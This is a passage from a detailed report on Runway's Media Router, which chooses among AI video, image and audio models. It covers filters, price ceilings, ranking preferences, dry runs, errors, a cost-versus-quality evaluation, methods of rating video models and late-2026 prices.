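A deny list avoids this maintenance, but it can let the look and price of the output change. Seedance 2.5 arrived on 7 August and gained 1080p output on 15 August, at 68 credits a second. If the router ranked it first for quality, a customer with a deny list and no price ceiling could start paying $6.80 for a ten-second clip. A deny list is therefore best combined with a price ceiling, particularly when the preference is quality.

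In its launch announcement, Runway promised rules for both providers and models, but the saved settings hold only model names, so a deny list can't block a provider's future models. A customer who wanted to avoid ByteDance in July could have denied every Seedance model then on sale, and Seedance 2.5 would still have become eligible two weeks later. The developer portal may have a shortcut for selecting all of a provider's models, but that would not cover later releases either. For a customer with a legal or contractual reason to avoid a provider, only an allow list is safe.

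### Price ceilings

The price ceiling excludes any model whose estimated cost for the request exceeds it. Customers can set separate, optional ceilings for video, images and audio, each a whole number of credits.

For video, the ceiling applies to the whole clip, so a model's eligibility depends on the clip's length. With a ceiling of 60 credits, Gen-4.5, at 12 credits a second, is eligible for a five-second clip but not a six-second one. Adding one second could therefore give the customer a cheaper model with a different look. Customers who order clips of very different lengths may need a separate configuration for each range of lengths.

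For images, under the specification, the ceiling applies to each image rather than to the whole request, and a routed request can ask for up to ten images. Runway nonetheless tells customers that with a ceiling, "a single request can never exceed the budget". If a customer sets a ceiling of 10 credits and orders four large images from Google's Nano Banana 2.1 at 6 credits each, the request passes the filter and costs 24 credits. A customer who needs a firm limit on each request has to set the ceiling to the budget divided by the number of images.

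### Ranking the eligible models

Runway asks the customer to choose a "single dimension" (cost, latency or quality), and its documentation describes each option in one line. Choosing cost favors the least expensive eligible model, latency the fastest and quality the best.

The specification is less clear, because Runway calls the preference there a "soft weighting when scoring eligible models", which could mean that the other two aims still count a little. Suppose one eligible model makes a poor clip for 50 credits and another makes an excellent one for 51. A router that sorts by price would choose the first model, but one that only gives price extra weight might choose the second.

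A customer could test this by allowing only two models that can both do the job, setting the preference to cost, and checking which one the router picks for a range of requests. If it ever picks the more expensive one, price isn't the only factor.

Runway also does not explain how Media Router chooses when the cheapest eligible models cost the same. For example, Gemini Omni Flash and Alibaba's WAN 3.0 both cost 10 credits a second at 720p. Runway's own Gen-4.5 costs 12, the same as Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro.

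The specification describes one optional exception to the ranking that the guides don't mention. Each account can run only a limited number of jobs at once on a given model. Normally, if the account has reached its limit for the top-ranked model, the job waits in a queue. If the customer turns on the capacity fallback, the router moves down the ranking until it finds a model that is below the account's limit, and the response lists the models it skipped. If all the models are at their limits, the job waits in the queue for the top-ranked one.

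This setting matters most to customers who choose latency, because without it the router can leave a request queued for the fastest model while a slightly slower one is free. Customers who choose cost may pay more at busy times when the setting is on, up to the price ceiling. The fallback covers only the account's own limits. Runway's documentation does not describe an automatic retry with another model when a generation fails.

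### What comes back

The router chooses a model before generation starts, so the shop learns which one it will get while the clip is still being made. The response lists the task number, the model and its provider, the configuration's ID, the preference and price ceiling that applied, the clip's length and aspect ratio, and the cost in credits. The link to the finished clip is temporary, so the shop's software has to download the file.

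Runway's documents describe the cost figure inconsistently. *Generating through a Model Router* calls it the "realized cost" of the generation, while the specification calls it an estimate based on current prices. An estimate makes more sense because the response arrives before the clip exists. The two are probably equal for most requests, but a customer who needs exact accounts should rely on Runway's usage reports.

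The customer pays the chosen model's standard rate. Runway warns in its guide for coding agents that a clip blocked by content moderation costs as much as a successful one. The price ceiling limits the cost of each attempt, so the total cost per usable clip can exceed it.

In the announcement, Runway promised that the response would show which model the router had used "and why", but the response gives little explanation. It repeats the customer's settings but leaves out the scores, the other eligible models, and how close the decision was. If the shop sees Gemini Omni Flash with a preference for cost, it can check the choice against the price list, but it would have no such reference if it had asked for quality.

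### Dry runs

A developer can test a request with a dry run by adding one line to it. The router applies its filters and ranking, then returns the model it would use and the estimated cost. Runway produces no clip and charges nothing, but the dry run counts towards the account's request limit.

Runway suggests that AI agents and other automated software create a configuration, try the request as a dry run, adjust the settings until the model and cost are right, and then send the same request for real. A person can use the same steps to check the price before ordering, for example, 5,000 clips.

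The router may choose a different model for the real request than it did in the dry run if Runway has since added a model or changed a price, or if the capacity fallback is on and the account has become busier. For a large order, it is worth comparing the model named in the first few real responses with the one from the dry run. A dry run also cannot show how good the clip will be.

### Configuration versions

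When a customer changes a configuration's rules, Runway saves them as a new version with a higher number. The new rules apply to every later request that uses the configuration's ID, but not to clips already ordered. Changing only the name or description does not create a new version. If the customer deletes the configuration, requests that use its ID fail.

One person can change a setting in the developer portal and alter what a live product generates, without the review that a code change would normally get. It is safer to save the new rules under a new ID, test them with dry runs, and only then switch the software to that ID.

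The version number identifies the customer's rules, but the router can choose one model in August and another in October under the same version, because the catalogue, the prices and Runway's rankings can all change. With Recipes, Runway's ready-made multi-step jobs, a developer can request the June 2026 version and keep its behaviour. Routed requests had no such option in August, and their responses did not include the configuration's version number. A customer who wants to know months later why a clip came from a certain model therefore needs to have kept a record.

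### A failed request and its repair

Suppose the shop now wants a 12-second banner and changes nothing else. Gemini Omni Flash can't make clips longer than ten seconds, so the capability filter removes it. Kling 3.0 Standard can make clips of up to 15 seconds, but 12 seconds at 13 credits per second comes to 156 credits, over the ceiling of 120. No model is left, so Runway returns an error with the code "no_eligible_model".

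The error includes the models that survived each filter and names the filter that removed the last of them. For the two models on the shop's list, it would show this:

| Filter | Still eligible |
|---|---|
| Capability | Kling 3.0 Standard |
| Prompt length | Kling 3.0 Standard |
| Supplied images, video or audio | Kling 3.0 Standard |
| Allow list | Kling 3.0 Standard |
| Price | None |

The error correctly gives the price filter as the cause, but the explanation is incomplete. Gemini Omni Flash would have been within the budget if the clip had been shorter, and the shop can see this only by noticing that the model dropped out at the first step. The real error would also be longer than the table, because the allow list comes fourth. The steps before it would include every model in the catalogue that can make such a clip, so the shop could see which ones it could add to the list.

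There are at least four ways to repair the request:

| Change | Model the router should pick | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the ceiling to 156 credits | Kling 3.0 Standard | 156 credits |
| Turn the sound off | Kling 3.0 Standard | 108 credits |
| Shorten the clip to ten seconds | Gemini Omni Flash | 100 credits |
| Add WAN 3.0 to the allow list | WAN 3.0 | 120 credits |

WAN 3.0 makes clips of up to 30 seconds with sound, so adding it is the only one of these fixes that changes neither the clip nor the budget. The shop would first have to decide whether it likes how WAN 3.0's clips look. A free dry run would confirm that the fix works.

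The error is one of the better parts of the design. If the router had silently shortened the clip or dropped the sound, the shop might not have noticed until the banner was on its website. Runway promised not to downgrade a customer's settings in this way.

The error also lists the models that passed the earlier filters, which a successful response does not. A customer can try to get this list by setting the video ceiling to one credit and sending a dry run. Every video model costs more than that, so the request should fail at the last filter.

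### The announcement and the documentation

Runway's launch announcement and its documentation describe the same service but differ on several points that affect how customers use it:

| | Announcement | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Scores models against "cost, quality and latency preferences" | The customer chooses one of the three |
| Price ceiling | Dollars per second of video, or per image | Credits per clip, image or piece of audio |
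| Lists | Providers and models | Models only |
| Explanation | Which model, "and why" | The model and the settings, without scores |

The announcement is inconsistent about whether customers choose a single preference. In its first step, the customer selects a preference "between cost, latency and quality", which matches the documentation. Only the third step suggests that all three count. The documentation describes no way to ask for a mix, such as 70% quality and 30% cost. The nearest equivalent is to choose quality and set a price ceiling.

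The difference in price ceilings matters more in practice. Credits convert easily to dollars, but a limit per second and a limit per clip can allow different models. A limit of 12 cents a second would allow Gen-4.5 for a clip of any length it can make. Any single limit per clip high enough to do the same would also allow much more expensive models for short clips.

Where the announcement and documentation disagree, the documentation is more reliable because it describes the settings Runway's software accepts. The announcement may reflect an earlier design or loose wording.

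The documented procedure hardly changed in the months after the launch. Runway's *Generating through a Model Router* read almost the same in September as on launch day, and both versions describe support for dry runs in Runway's programming libraries as "coming soon". Runway's changelog up to 13 October has only one entry for Media Router, from launch day. The catalogue grew over the same period, so a customer with a deny list could see different choices without any announced change to the router.

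### What Runway has not disclosed

Runway has published far more about the filters than about the ranking. It does not say how it measures quality, even though its announcement called quality "a far more complex dimension" for media than for language. It could use human votes, automatic scores, public rankings or its own staff's opinion. It is also unclear whether each model has one quality score or separate scores for different jobs, such as animating a photograph and editing footage.

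Speed is easier to define, but Runway also doesn't say how the router measures it. A model's latency depends on the clip's length and resolution and on how busy the servers are. The router might use live measurements, averages from the past month or a fixed table. With a fixed table, it would keep choosing a normally fast model even when that model was running slowly.

Runway also gives no schedule for updating the rankings. Its promise that routing "keeps pace" with new models guarantees only that they become eligible. The router needs an estimate of a new model's performance to rank it for quality or latency, and there may be little evidence on launch day. Wang's experiment showed that scores based on so little evidence can make a router worse. Runway does not explain how it handles a new model until more evidence is available.

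The largest unknown is whether the content of the prompt affects the choice. The only documented use of the prompt is a length check. Nothing in the specification indicates that the router distinguishes a close-up of a face from a car chase, as a predictive router would try to do. OpenRouter, by contrast, says its router rates eleven aspects of each request. If Media Router ignores content, it would send all requests with a preference for quality and the same technical requirements to the same model until the ranking changed.

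If Media Router is one ranking with filters in front of it, that is not necessarily a bad design. In the study by Tam and colleagues, a trained router picked the viewers' favourite text-to-video clip only about three percentage points more often than a rule that always used the best overall model. But "the best model for every request" would overstate what such a router does.

Customers can test for free whether the router takes a prompt's content into account. They could write 50 very different prompts and send them all as dry runs within a few minutes, with quality as the preference and the same length, shape and other settings. If the router picks several models while the capacity fallback is off, content probably matters. If it picks the same model every time, either it ignores content or that model ranks first for all 50 prompts. The second explanation becomes less likely as the prompts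 become more varied.

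## The September 2026 test of cost against quality

On 24 September 2026, two months after the launch, Runway published an evaluation of Media Router on its developer news pages. The test used 250 image-to-video prompts, each consisting of a still picture for the model to animate and a written instruction. According to gen-ai.news' *Evaluating Cost vs. Quality Using Runway Model Router* (2026), which summarises Runway's article of the same title, Runway ran the prompts through several router configurations. It measured each configuration's cost per generation and how many of its clips were good enough to use in a real product. No configuration was best on both measures.

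The gen-ai.news summary gives no figures for costs or usable rates, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. It also leaves out the settings of each configuration, the models chosen, the judges and the exact definition of a usable clip. Runway's own article may contain the missing figures and details.

The general finding is plausible, but it would probably hold without a router. If a developer ran the same prompts through a cheap model and a better, more expensive one, neither would be best on both cost and quality. The finding therefore suggests that Media Router's settings have an effect, but it doesn't show whether routing gave better value than using a single model throughout.

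Runway sells the product it tested, and a seller has a lot of latitude in defining "usable". A lenient threshold makes cheap models look nearly as good as expensive ones. The test also covers only image-to-video, so it does not measure routing for still images or audio. In image-to-video, the supplied picture already fixes much of the subject, colour and composition, so a model that does well may still be poor at inventing a scene from text.

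### Cost per usable clip

A customer can combine the two measures in Runway's test into one number, the average total cost C of getting one usable clip. Suppose each attempt costs p and has the same chance u of producing a usable clip, however many have failed before it, and the customer keeps ordering until a clip is usable.

The first attempt costs p. With probability 1 − u it fails, and the customer is back at the start, with an expected cost of C still to come:

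C = p + (1 − u)C

Solving this gives C = p/u. The average number of attempts is 1/u. If someone has to review every clip at a cost of r per attempt, the formula becomes C = (p + r)/u.

Here is an invented example with two models:

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | 16 credits | 60 credits |
| Chance of a usable clip | 20% | 80% |
| Average number of attempts | 5 | 1.25 |
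| Cost per usable clip, free review | 80 credits | **75 credits** |
| Cost per usable clip, review at 20 credits per attempt | 180 credits | **100 credits** |

The cheap model costs about a quarter as much as the expensive one per attempt, but slightly more per usable clip. With the reviewer's time included, it costs almost twice as much per usable clip. Twenty credits (20 cents) is a modest allowance for review, since it pays for 24 seconds of work at $30 an hour.

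The cheap 16-credit model would break even if about 21% of its clips were usable when review is free, or 36% with the review cost included. According to Runway's documentation, Media Router's cost preference favors the lowest price per attempt, so it would pick this model in both cases.

A test with 250 prompts might not settle a case this close. With one clip per prompt, a measured usable rate of 20% or 80% has a margin of error of about five percentage points at 95% confidence. If review were free, the cheap model could cost anywhere from 64 to 106 credits per usable clip, and the expensive model from 71 to 80. The test would easily show which model was more reliable, but not which cost less per usable clip. If reviewing each clip cost 20 credits, the ranges would not overlap.

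The simple formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it can underestimate the cost when some prompts are harder than others. Suppose the cheap model succeeds 35% of the time on half of the prompts and 5% of the time on the other half, for an average of 20%. A shop that needs a clip for every product would spend about 46 credits on each easy prompt and 320 on each hard one. That averages 183 credits, while the formula gives 80. The formula still works with the average rate for a customer who orders each clip once and discards the failures. For everyone else, a test needs several attempts per prompt, because a single failure could be due to a hard prompt or bad luck.

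Customers can also lower the cost by rejecting bad results as drafts. Four days after publishing its test, Runway added a draft mode for ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, which produces a low-resolution preview that the customer can later enhance to 1080p. If a draft costs d, the full version costs f, and a share u of attempts is usable, the expected cost of a usable video is d/u + f with drafts, compared with f/u for ordering full versions until one is usable. Drafts save money when u is below 1 − d/f, or about 71% at Runway's rates of 20 and 68 credits a second. This calculation leaves out review costs and assumes that a usable draft stays usable after enhancement.

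### How people compare videos

Judging whether a clip is usable involves only that clip, but most public rankings of video models are based on comparisons between two clips. *Benchmarking Single-Factor Physical Video-to-Audio Generation* (2026) used comparisons in its listening test because people who score one result at a time may miss small differences between models of similar quality.

*WorldJen* (2026) is an example of a careful comparison. Seven people compared clips from six models on 50 prompts and cast 2,696 votes, between three and four for each pair of clips. They saw the clips labelled "Video A" and "Video B", in random left-right order, and could not vote until both were playing. They had to choose one, but could say whether it was much, clearly or slightly better.

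A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into a ranking. It gives each model a strength, π, and finds the strengths that best explain all the votes together. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) states the rule in its usual form, in which the chance that a viewer prefers model A to model B is

π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Elo-type ratings express the same thing on a more familiar scale. If a model's rating R is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus any constant, the chance becomes

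1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the spring 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis that Reka reproduced, HappyHorse 1.0 had 1368 points and Seedance 2.0, in second place, had 1271. With a gap of 97 points, viewers should prefer HappyHorse in about 64 of 100 comparisons between the two.

Small gaps between scores may not reflect a real difference in quality. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led the image-to-video ranking on Arena, a public voting site, with 1449 points. ByteDance's paper on the model, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), gives a margin of error of 11 points either way, even after 6,998 votes. In *VibeVideoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that make videos by writing code, a 39-point lead was too small to separate the top two systems.

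Scores from different rankings aren't comparable either. Seedance 2.0 scored 1450 points for text-to-video on Arena, 179 more than in the ranking that Reka reproduced, because each ranking has its own zero point, voters, prompts and competing models.

Even the size of a rating point can vary between studies. *T2AV-Compass* (2025) gave Veo 3.1 a lead of about 405 points over Alibaba's Wan 2.6 for video with sound. On the usual scale, that lead predicts that Veo would win 91% of their direct comparisons, but it won 76.5%. The study may have used natural logarithms, which make every gap 2.3 times as large. On that scale, the same lead would predict about 73%.

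Customers also can't tell from a rating how many clips will be usable, because a 200-point gap can separate two bad models or two excellent ones. To measure the usable rate, people have to judge each clip against a fixed standard. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) collected both fixed-standard and comparative judgments for nine video models. Each model received the same 500 prompt-and-image pairs, and five annotations of every clip gave 22,500 individual ratings. For a router, that design would supply both the usable rate and the ranking.

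People who vote on finished clips don't see the ones that were never delivered. When *VibeVideoBench* counted missing videos as zero in one of its rankings, the system Argon fell from fourth place to seventh and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from ninth to sixth. A customer who needs a clip should count a missing one as unusable, so u must account for technical failures as well as ugly results.

### Automatic scores and AI judges

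Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so researchers also use programs to score videos. VBench, an academic benchmark introduced in 2023, divides video quality into 16 dimensions and measures each with a suitable tool. For example, to check whether a subject looks the same throughout a video, it converts each frame into a list of numbers describing its content and measures how similar the lists are. Other dimensions cover flicker, smoothness of motion, and whether the objects and colours in the prompt appear.

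A completely still video would score very well on consistency, so VBench also measures how much the picture moves. A test like Runway's could have the same problem, because a model that barely animates the customer's photograph would preserve the product perfectly but make a useless clip. Whoever combines the dimensions into one score has to decide how much weight to give movement relative to consistency, and the right balance depends on the job.

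Wang tested how well automatic measures predict which of two clips a person will prefer, using prompts from VBench and two other sets. The best single measure was right 66.2% of the time and a combination of measures 68.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. People sometimes disagree with one another too, and Tam and colleagues point out that different users may prefer different models for the same request. Runway avoided part of this problem by counting usable clips, because viewers agree more about which clips have failed than about which good clip is best.

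AI judges are multimodal models that look at a video, usually as a series of frames, and score it or compare it with another. They can rank whole systems very well. In *VibeVideoBench*, their ranking of nine systems, counting only delivered videos, correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking (1 is a perfect match). Those videos came from code written by AI agents, so the judges might do worse on the realistic footage that Runway's customers usually order.

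A judge can also rank systems correctly while making many mistakes about individual clips, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 70% of prompts, and an AI judge picks the opposite model from them on a random 30%. The judge will pick A on 58% of prompts (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Over 250 prompts, it will rank A first more than 99% of the time.

Cost per usable clip is less forgiving because it depends on the actual usable rates, and a judge that is too lenient distorts them unevenly. Take the two invented models from the table above, and a judge that accepts 90% of the usable clips and 30% of the unusable ones:

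| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| True usable rate | 20% | 80% |
| Rate according to the judge | 42% | 78% |
| True cost per usable clip | 80 credits | **75 credits** |
| Cost according to the judge | **38 credits** | 77 credits |

The judge ranks the models correctly for quality but makes the cheap one look like better value than it is. The bad clips it wrongly accepts come mostly from the cheap model, which produces more bad clips. If Runway used an AI judge, the usable rates need to be checked against human decisions on a sample of the same clips, even if the judge and the humans rank the models in the same order.

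### When the average is wrong for a prompt

Even an accurate ranking describes a model's average performance over many prompts and viewers. Suppose 80% of a test's prompts show scenery, and viewers prefer model A to model B on 70% of those. The other 20% need readable text, and viewers prefer A on only 10% of those. Overall, A wins 58% of comparisons and leads by about 56 points. A router that followed this ranking would send prompts for shop signs and price tags to A, even though viewers usually prefer B when the text must be readable.

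*T2VTextBench* (2025), which had people judge the writing in generated videos, found something similar. More expensive models generally did better, but Kling, which was not among the cheap ones, could not produce text at all, and Alibaba's Wan 2.1, which was free to use, came second. Yet versions of Kling placed fifth and seventh in the general Artificial Analysis ranking that August. These may have been newer than the version tested for text, and today's Kling models are several generations newer, so the result is useful as an example rather than as advice about Kling.

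A predictive router can avoid this mistake because it estimates quality for each prompt. Li and colleagues trained a separate estimator for each measure of image quality, so that the router could favor sharpness for one customer and a close match with the prompt for another.

The benefit is also easy to overestimate. Generative models start from random noise, so the same model can make both good and bad clips from the same prompt. If a researcher generates one clip per model and picks the best for each prompt, part of the apparent improvement is luck. Wang ran the open models again with different random starting points, and only 47% of the advantage from picking the best option for each prompt was reproducible. The reproducible part was partly predictable from the prompt.

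Runway has not disclosed how Media Router ranks quality or whether the ranking depends on the prompt's content. gen-ai.news writes that developers can configure the router to move up to more capable models "when the prompt demands it", but Runway describes no such setting in its documentation. Until Runway clarifies this, a shop that needs legible text in some of its videos should create a separate configuration for them, with an allow list of models that have passed the shop's own test.

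### What the router has to beat

The most obvious baseline is one fixed model. Runway argues that teams choose a model and keep it too long, so a fair test should include the model that a typical team would have kept. Microsoft (2026) similarly tells developers using its language-model router to check, on their own prompts, whether the router matches or beats the single model they would otherwise pick, and to include the router's fees and any delay it causes. Media Router adds no separate fee to the model's price, which makes the cost comparison simpler.

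A convincing test would run every eligible model on all 250 prompts. Comparing the router with just one older model isn't enough, because the router could win merely by having access to newer ones. If any single model produced as many usable clips as the router for the same money, the customer could specify that model in the code and skip the router, at least until the catalogue changed.

Choosing at random among the eligible models is a weaker baseline, but it would show whether the router's choices contain any useful information. A better random control keeps the router's split between models, such as 60% of prompts to one and 40% to another, but shuffles which prompts go to each. The router and the control then cost about the same, and any difference in quality beyond chance must come from matching prompts to models.

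LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* used this control to test two ways of routing requests among three Gemini language models. Both saved about 58% compared with always using the most expensive model, but their accuracy differed. On 90 questions with exact answers, the router that used the meaning of a request got 82 right and did significantly better than the shuffled control. The other, which used fixed rules to estimate how complex a request was, got 71 right and did not do significantly better than the control.

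The fixed baseline can be a mix of models. If a customer sends half of the requests at random to the 16-credit model from the earlier example and half to the 60-credit one, the average price is 38 credits and half of the clips are usable. A router that achieves the same has added nothing, even though it beats the cheap model on quality and the expensive one on price. Wang's benchmark therefore compares routers with the best mix that ignores the prompt. Runway's test needs the same comparison, because a series of random mixes would also produce the result that "no configuration was best on both".

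Each of Runway's configurations may have sent nearly all of the 250 requests to one model. This would have happened if the requests all asked for the same length and resolution and the router ignored the content of the prompts. The evaluation would then have compared a few video models labeled as router settings, which could still be useful to a customer but would not show that automatic selection works. A count of how often each configuration chose each model would show whether this happened.

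### Repeating the test with today's catalogue

Since September, the router has gained at least 11 new candidates for the task Runway tested, animating a still picture. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite arrived on 1 October. Runway's *API Changelog & Updates* gives its price as 3 credits a second at 720p, less than half the price of MiniMax H3 Max at a similar resolution. Seven Kling models followed on 13 October, and Releasebot's *Runway API Updates & Release Notes* lists three more models in November: Kling 4.0 Flash, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and Seedance 2.5 Flash.

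A configuration that favors cost and has no allow list could now choose a model that was not on Runway's API during the test, and the published usable rates would not apply to that model. The rates should be more reliable for a configuration whose allow list has not changed, although a model or its price can also change while its name stays the same.

Customers can run a similar test, starting by sending all their prompts as free dry runs. If a configuration picks the same model every time, it needs no separate comparison with that model. Customers can then generate the clips, hide the model names, and have the people who normally approve videos decide which ones they would publish. According to Releasebot, developers have been able to label requests and see spending by label since 18 November, which should make it easier to track each configuration separately.

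Generating a five-second clip for each of 250 prompts would cost $150 for each configuration or fixed model, at 12 credits a second. One person spending 24 seconds on each clip could review each set in an hour and 40 minutes.

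## What the cheapest choice costs at late-2026 prices

According to *API Pricing & Costs*, Runway bills a routed request at the standard rate of the model that Media Router picks. The document lists no separate fee for routing, so a Gen-4.5 clip costs the same whether the router or the customer's code chose the model. Sales tax may also apply, depending on the customer's location.

The prices below come from that list as of 23 November 2026, unless another date is given. Runway changes them often, and the list did not yet include Seedance 2.5 Flash, which had arrived a week earlier.

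### A five-second clip

Suppose an online shop wants to turn a product photograph into a five-second video at 720p. These five models can all do it:

| Model | Calculation | Credits per clip | 10,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite | 5 × 3 + 1 | 16 | $1,600 |
| Gen-4 Turbo | 5 × 5 | 25 | $2,500 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 5 × 7 + 1 | 36 | $3,600 |
| Gen-4.5 | 5 × 12 | 60 | $6,000 |
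| Seedance 2.5 | 5 × 30 | 150 | $15,000 |

The extra credit for Grok Imagine Lite and Gemini covers the start image. For 10,000 clips, the most expensive model costs $13,400 more than the cheapest. All the other models on the list cost between 16 and 150 credits for this clip, with Seedance 2.0 also at 150. Several are priced between Gemini and Gen-4.5, including Kling 4.0 Flash at 47 credits and WAN 3.0 at 50.

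Google's Veo 3.1 costs 40 credits a second with sound. According to its August specification, Runway offers Veo 3.1 clips only in lengths of four, six or eight seconds, which cost 160, 240 or 320 credits. The router should therefore exclude Veo from any five-second request.

With the preference set to cost, the router should pick Grok Imagine Lite. Its value depends on how many of its clips the shop can use. If review is free, Grok Imagine Lite costs less per usable clip than Gen-4.5 as long as its usable rate is more than 27% of Gen-4.5's (16/60). To beat Gen-4 Turbo, its usable rate must be more than 64% of Turbo's, which leaves much less room for unusable clips.

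When it launched the router, Runway argued that even a fraction of a cent matters across a million requests a year. Price differences between video models are usually much larger. The nine-cent difference between Grok Imagine Lite and Gen-4 Turbo would come to $90,000 on a million clips.

### Higher resolutions

The cheapest model changes with the resolution. For the same five seconds from one start image, the two ends of the price list are:

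| Resolution | Cheapest | Credits | Most expensive | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | Grok Imagine Lite | 11 | Seedance 2.5 | 100 |
| 720p | Grok Imagine Lite | 16 | Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 | 150 |
| 1080p | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 51 | Seedance 2.5 | 340 |
| 4K | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 106 | Seedance 2.0 | 750 |

Grok Imagine Lite is no longer the cheapest model at 1080p, because its rate rises from 3 to 14 credits a second and the clip costs 71 credits. Its 1080p output is an enlarged 720p clip. At these prices, a shop that asks for 1080p at the lowest cost should not receive that output unless the shop's rules exclude the cheaper models.

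Making a cheap clip and then upscaling it to 4K costs more than generating a 4K clip with Gemini. Runway charges 1.2 cents a frame for Magnific's video upscaler at 4K, so upscaling five seconds of video at 24 frames a second (120 frames) costs 144 credits. The original clip costs another 16 credits, for a total of 160, compared with 106 for the Gemini clip.

If a request leaves out the resolution, the router fills in a default. The shop should always state the resolution it wants, because asking for 1080p instead of 720p more than triples the lowest available price.

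### Price ceilings and clip length

Suppose the shop allows only the three cheapest models in the first table and sets a ceiling of 40 credits. All three are eligible for a five-second clip, but longer clips exclude them one by one:

| Length at 720p | Grok Imagine Lite | Gen-4 Turbo | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| 8 seconds | 25 | 40 | 57, over the ceiling |
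| 10 seconds | 31 | 50, over the ceiling | 71, over the ceiling |
| 14 seconds | 43, over the ceiling | Too long for the model | 99, over the ceiling |

If the ceiling is K credits, the start image costs s credits and each second of video costs r credits, the longest affordable clip is (K − s)/r seconds, rounded down. For Grok Imagine Lite, that is 39/3, or 13 seconds.

If the router sorts by price, a ceiling never changes its choice when the preference is cost. The cheapest model is always the last to go over the ceiling, so the ceiling can only turn an expensive request into an error. That is still useful protection against a bug that orders 30-second clips.

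With quality as the preference, the ceiling does affect the choice. If the router ranked Gemini above Gen-4 Turbo and Gen-4 Turbo above Grok Imagine Lite, the shop would get Gemini for five-second clips, Gen-4 Turbo for eight-second ones and Grok Imagine Lite for ten-second ones, all from one configuration.

Runway does not explain whether the router's estimate includes small charges such as the credit for a start image. The shop can check by allowing only Grok Imagine Lite, setting the ceiling to 15 credits and sending the five-second request as a dry run. The clip costs 16 credits with the start image, so the request should fail. If it passes, the estimate leaves out the image charge.

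### When a discount ends

A price change can change which model the router picks, even if the shop changes nothing. Runway sold Kling 4.0 at a 20% discount until the end of 30 November 2026 (UTC). A five-second clip at 720p has a list price of 5 × 15.7 = 78.5 credits, which Runway rounds up to 79. The discount lowered that to 63.2, which Runway rounded up to 64.

Seedance 2.0 Mini costs 75 credits for the same clip. A router choosing between only these two models by cost should have picked Kling in November and switched to Seedance on 1 December. The bill for 10,000 clips would have risen from $6,400 to $7,500. Staying with Kling would have cost $7,900, so switching saves $400, or about 5%, but changes how the clips look.

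The price difference is small enough that an earlier price cut changes which model the router picks. According to Runway's changelog, Seedance 2.0 Mini cost 16 credits a second at its June launch, or 80 for five seconds. At that rate, the router would have stayed with Kling, which would have been one credit cheaper.

All this assumes the router accounts for temporary discounts. Runway says its cost estimates are based on current prices, which suggests it does. If the router used list prices instead, it would have picked Seedance in November too, and the shop would have paid 11 credits more per clip than necessary. Customers can check this with a dry run during a future discount.

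### Sound and reference material

Kling 3.0 Standard costs 45 credits for five seconds of silent video and 65 with sound. Sound is on by default, so a shop that doesn't need it pays 44% more if it forgets to turn it off. The setting can also change which model is cheapest. With sound, Kling 4.0 Flash is cheaper than Kling 3.0 Standard, at 47 credits. If the shop asks for silent video, the router has to use Kling 3.0 Standard of the two, because Flash can't turn its sound off.

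Reference videos can cost much more. Customers supply them to guide the movement or style of a new clip, and Runway bills them differently for each model. Here is the cost of a five-second clip at 720p, made from text, with and without a ten-second reference video:

| Model | Without reference | With reference | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 35 | 45 | 29% |
| Kling 4.0 Flash | 47 | 95 | 102% |
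| Kling 4.0, list price | 79 | 141 | 78% |
| Seedance 2.5 | 150 | 300 | 100% |

Each second of reference video adds one credit with Gemini and 15 with Seedance 2.5. For Kling 4.0 Flash with a reference video, Runway charges 6.3 credits for each second of the new clip, plus 6.3 credits for each second of the clip or the reference, whichever is longer. Any reference from one to five seconds long therefore raises the price of a five-second clip from 47 to 63 credits.

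Reference images affect the cost of video less than the cost of still images. For video, Runway charges one credit per reference image with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, two with MiniMax H3 and nothing with Seedance 2.5. For still images, the shop has to check whether Runway charges for the references once or for every picture. Four pictures based on three references cost an extra 3 credits with Grok Imagine Image 2, but an extra 12 with GPT Image 2.5.

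### Minimum charges

Most of the minimum charges on Runway's video list have no effect on an ordinary order. Seedance 2.5 has a minimum of 80 credits, but its shortest clip, at four seconds, already costs 80 at the lowest rate of 20 credits a second. The same is true of Seedance 2.0 and its Fast and Mini versions, Kling 4.0 Flash, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

Minimum charges matter more for audio. ByteDance's Seed Audio costs a quarter of a credit per second, with a minimum of five credits. ElevenLabs' sound-effects model costs one credit per second if the customer sets a length. A three-second door slam therefore costs five credits from Seed Audio and three from ElevenLabs. The two cost the same at five seconds, and Seed Audio is cheaper for anything longer.

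For speech, Eleven v4 also has a minimum charge of one credit per request. Its rate has been five credits per 1,000 characters since the introductory price ended in October, so a 50-character product name costs one credit instead of 0.25. A shop with thousands of short lines could save money by combining several in one script and cutting up the recording.

### Still images

Users may not be able to get the lowest listed image prices through the router. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 costs one credit per 1K or 2K picture at low quality and 20 at high quality. Routed requests had no quality setting in August, and the model's default is high. If the router uses that default, 10,000 pictures cost $2,000 instead of $100.

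Ideogram 4.5 costs four credits at low quality, but it defaults to high quality, which costs 25, for pictures made from text alone. Meta's Muse Image costs one credit at any resolution and has no quality levels, so it is probably the router's cheapest choice for any picture it can make.

### Requests that moderation blocks

The shop also pays full price for blocked requests under Runway's *Content Moderation System* as of July 2026. If moderation blocked 3% of an order for 10,000 clips, the shop would lose $48 with Grok Imagine Lite and $450 with Seedance 2.5.

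In May 2025, Runway still refunded blocked requests but warned that the policy might change. Other companies have been more generous. The video-model maker Vidu promised in April 2026, in its *Content Moderation*, to return the credits for blocked requests.

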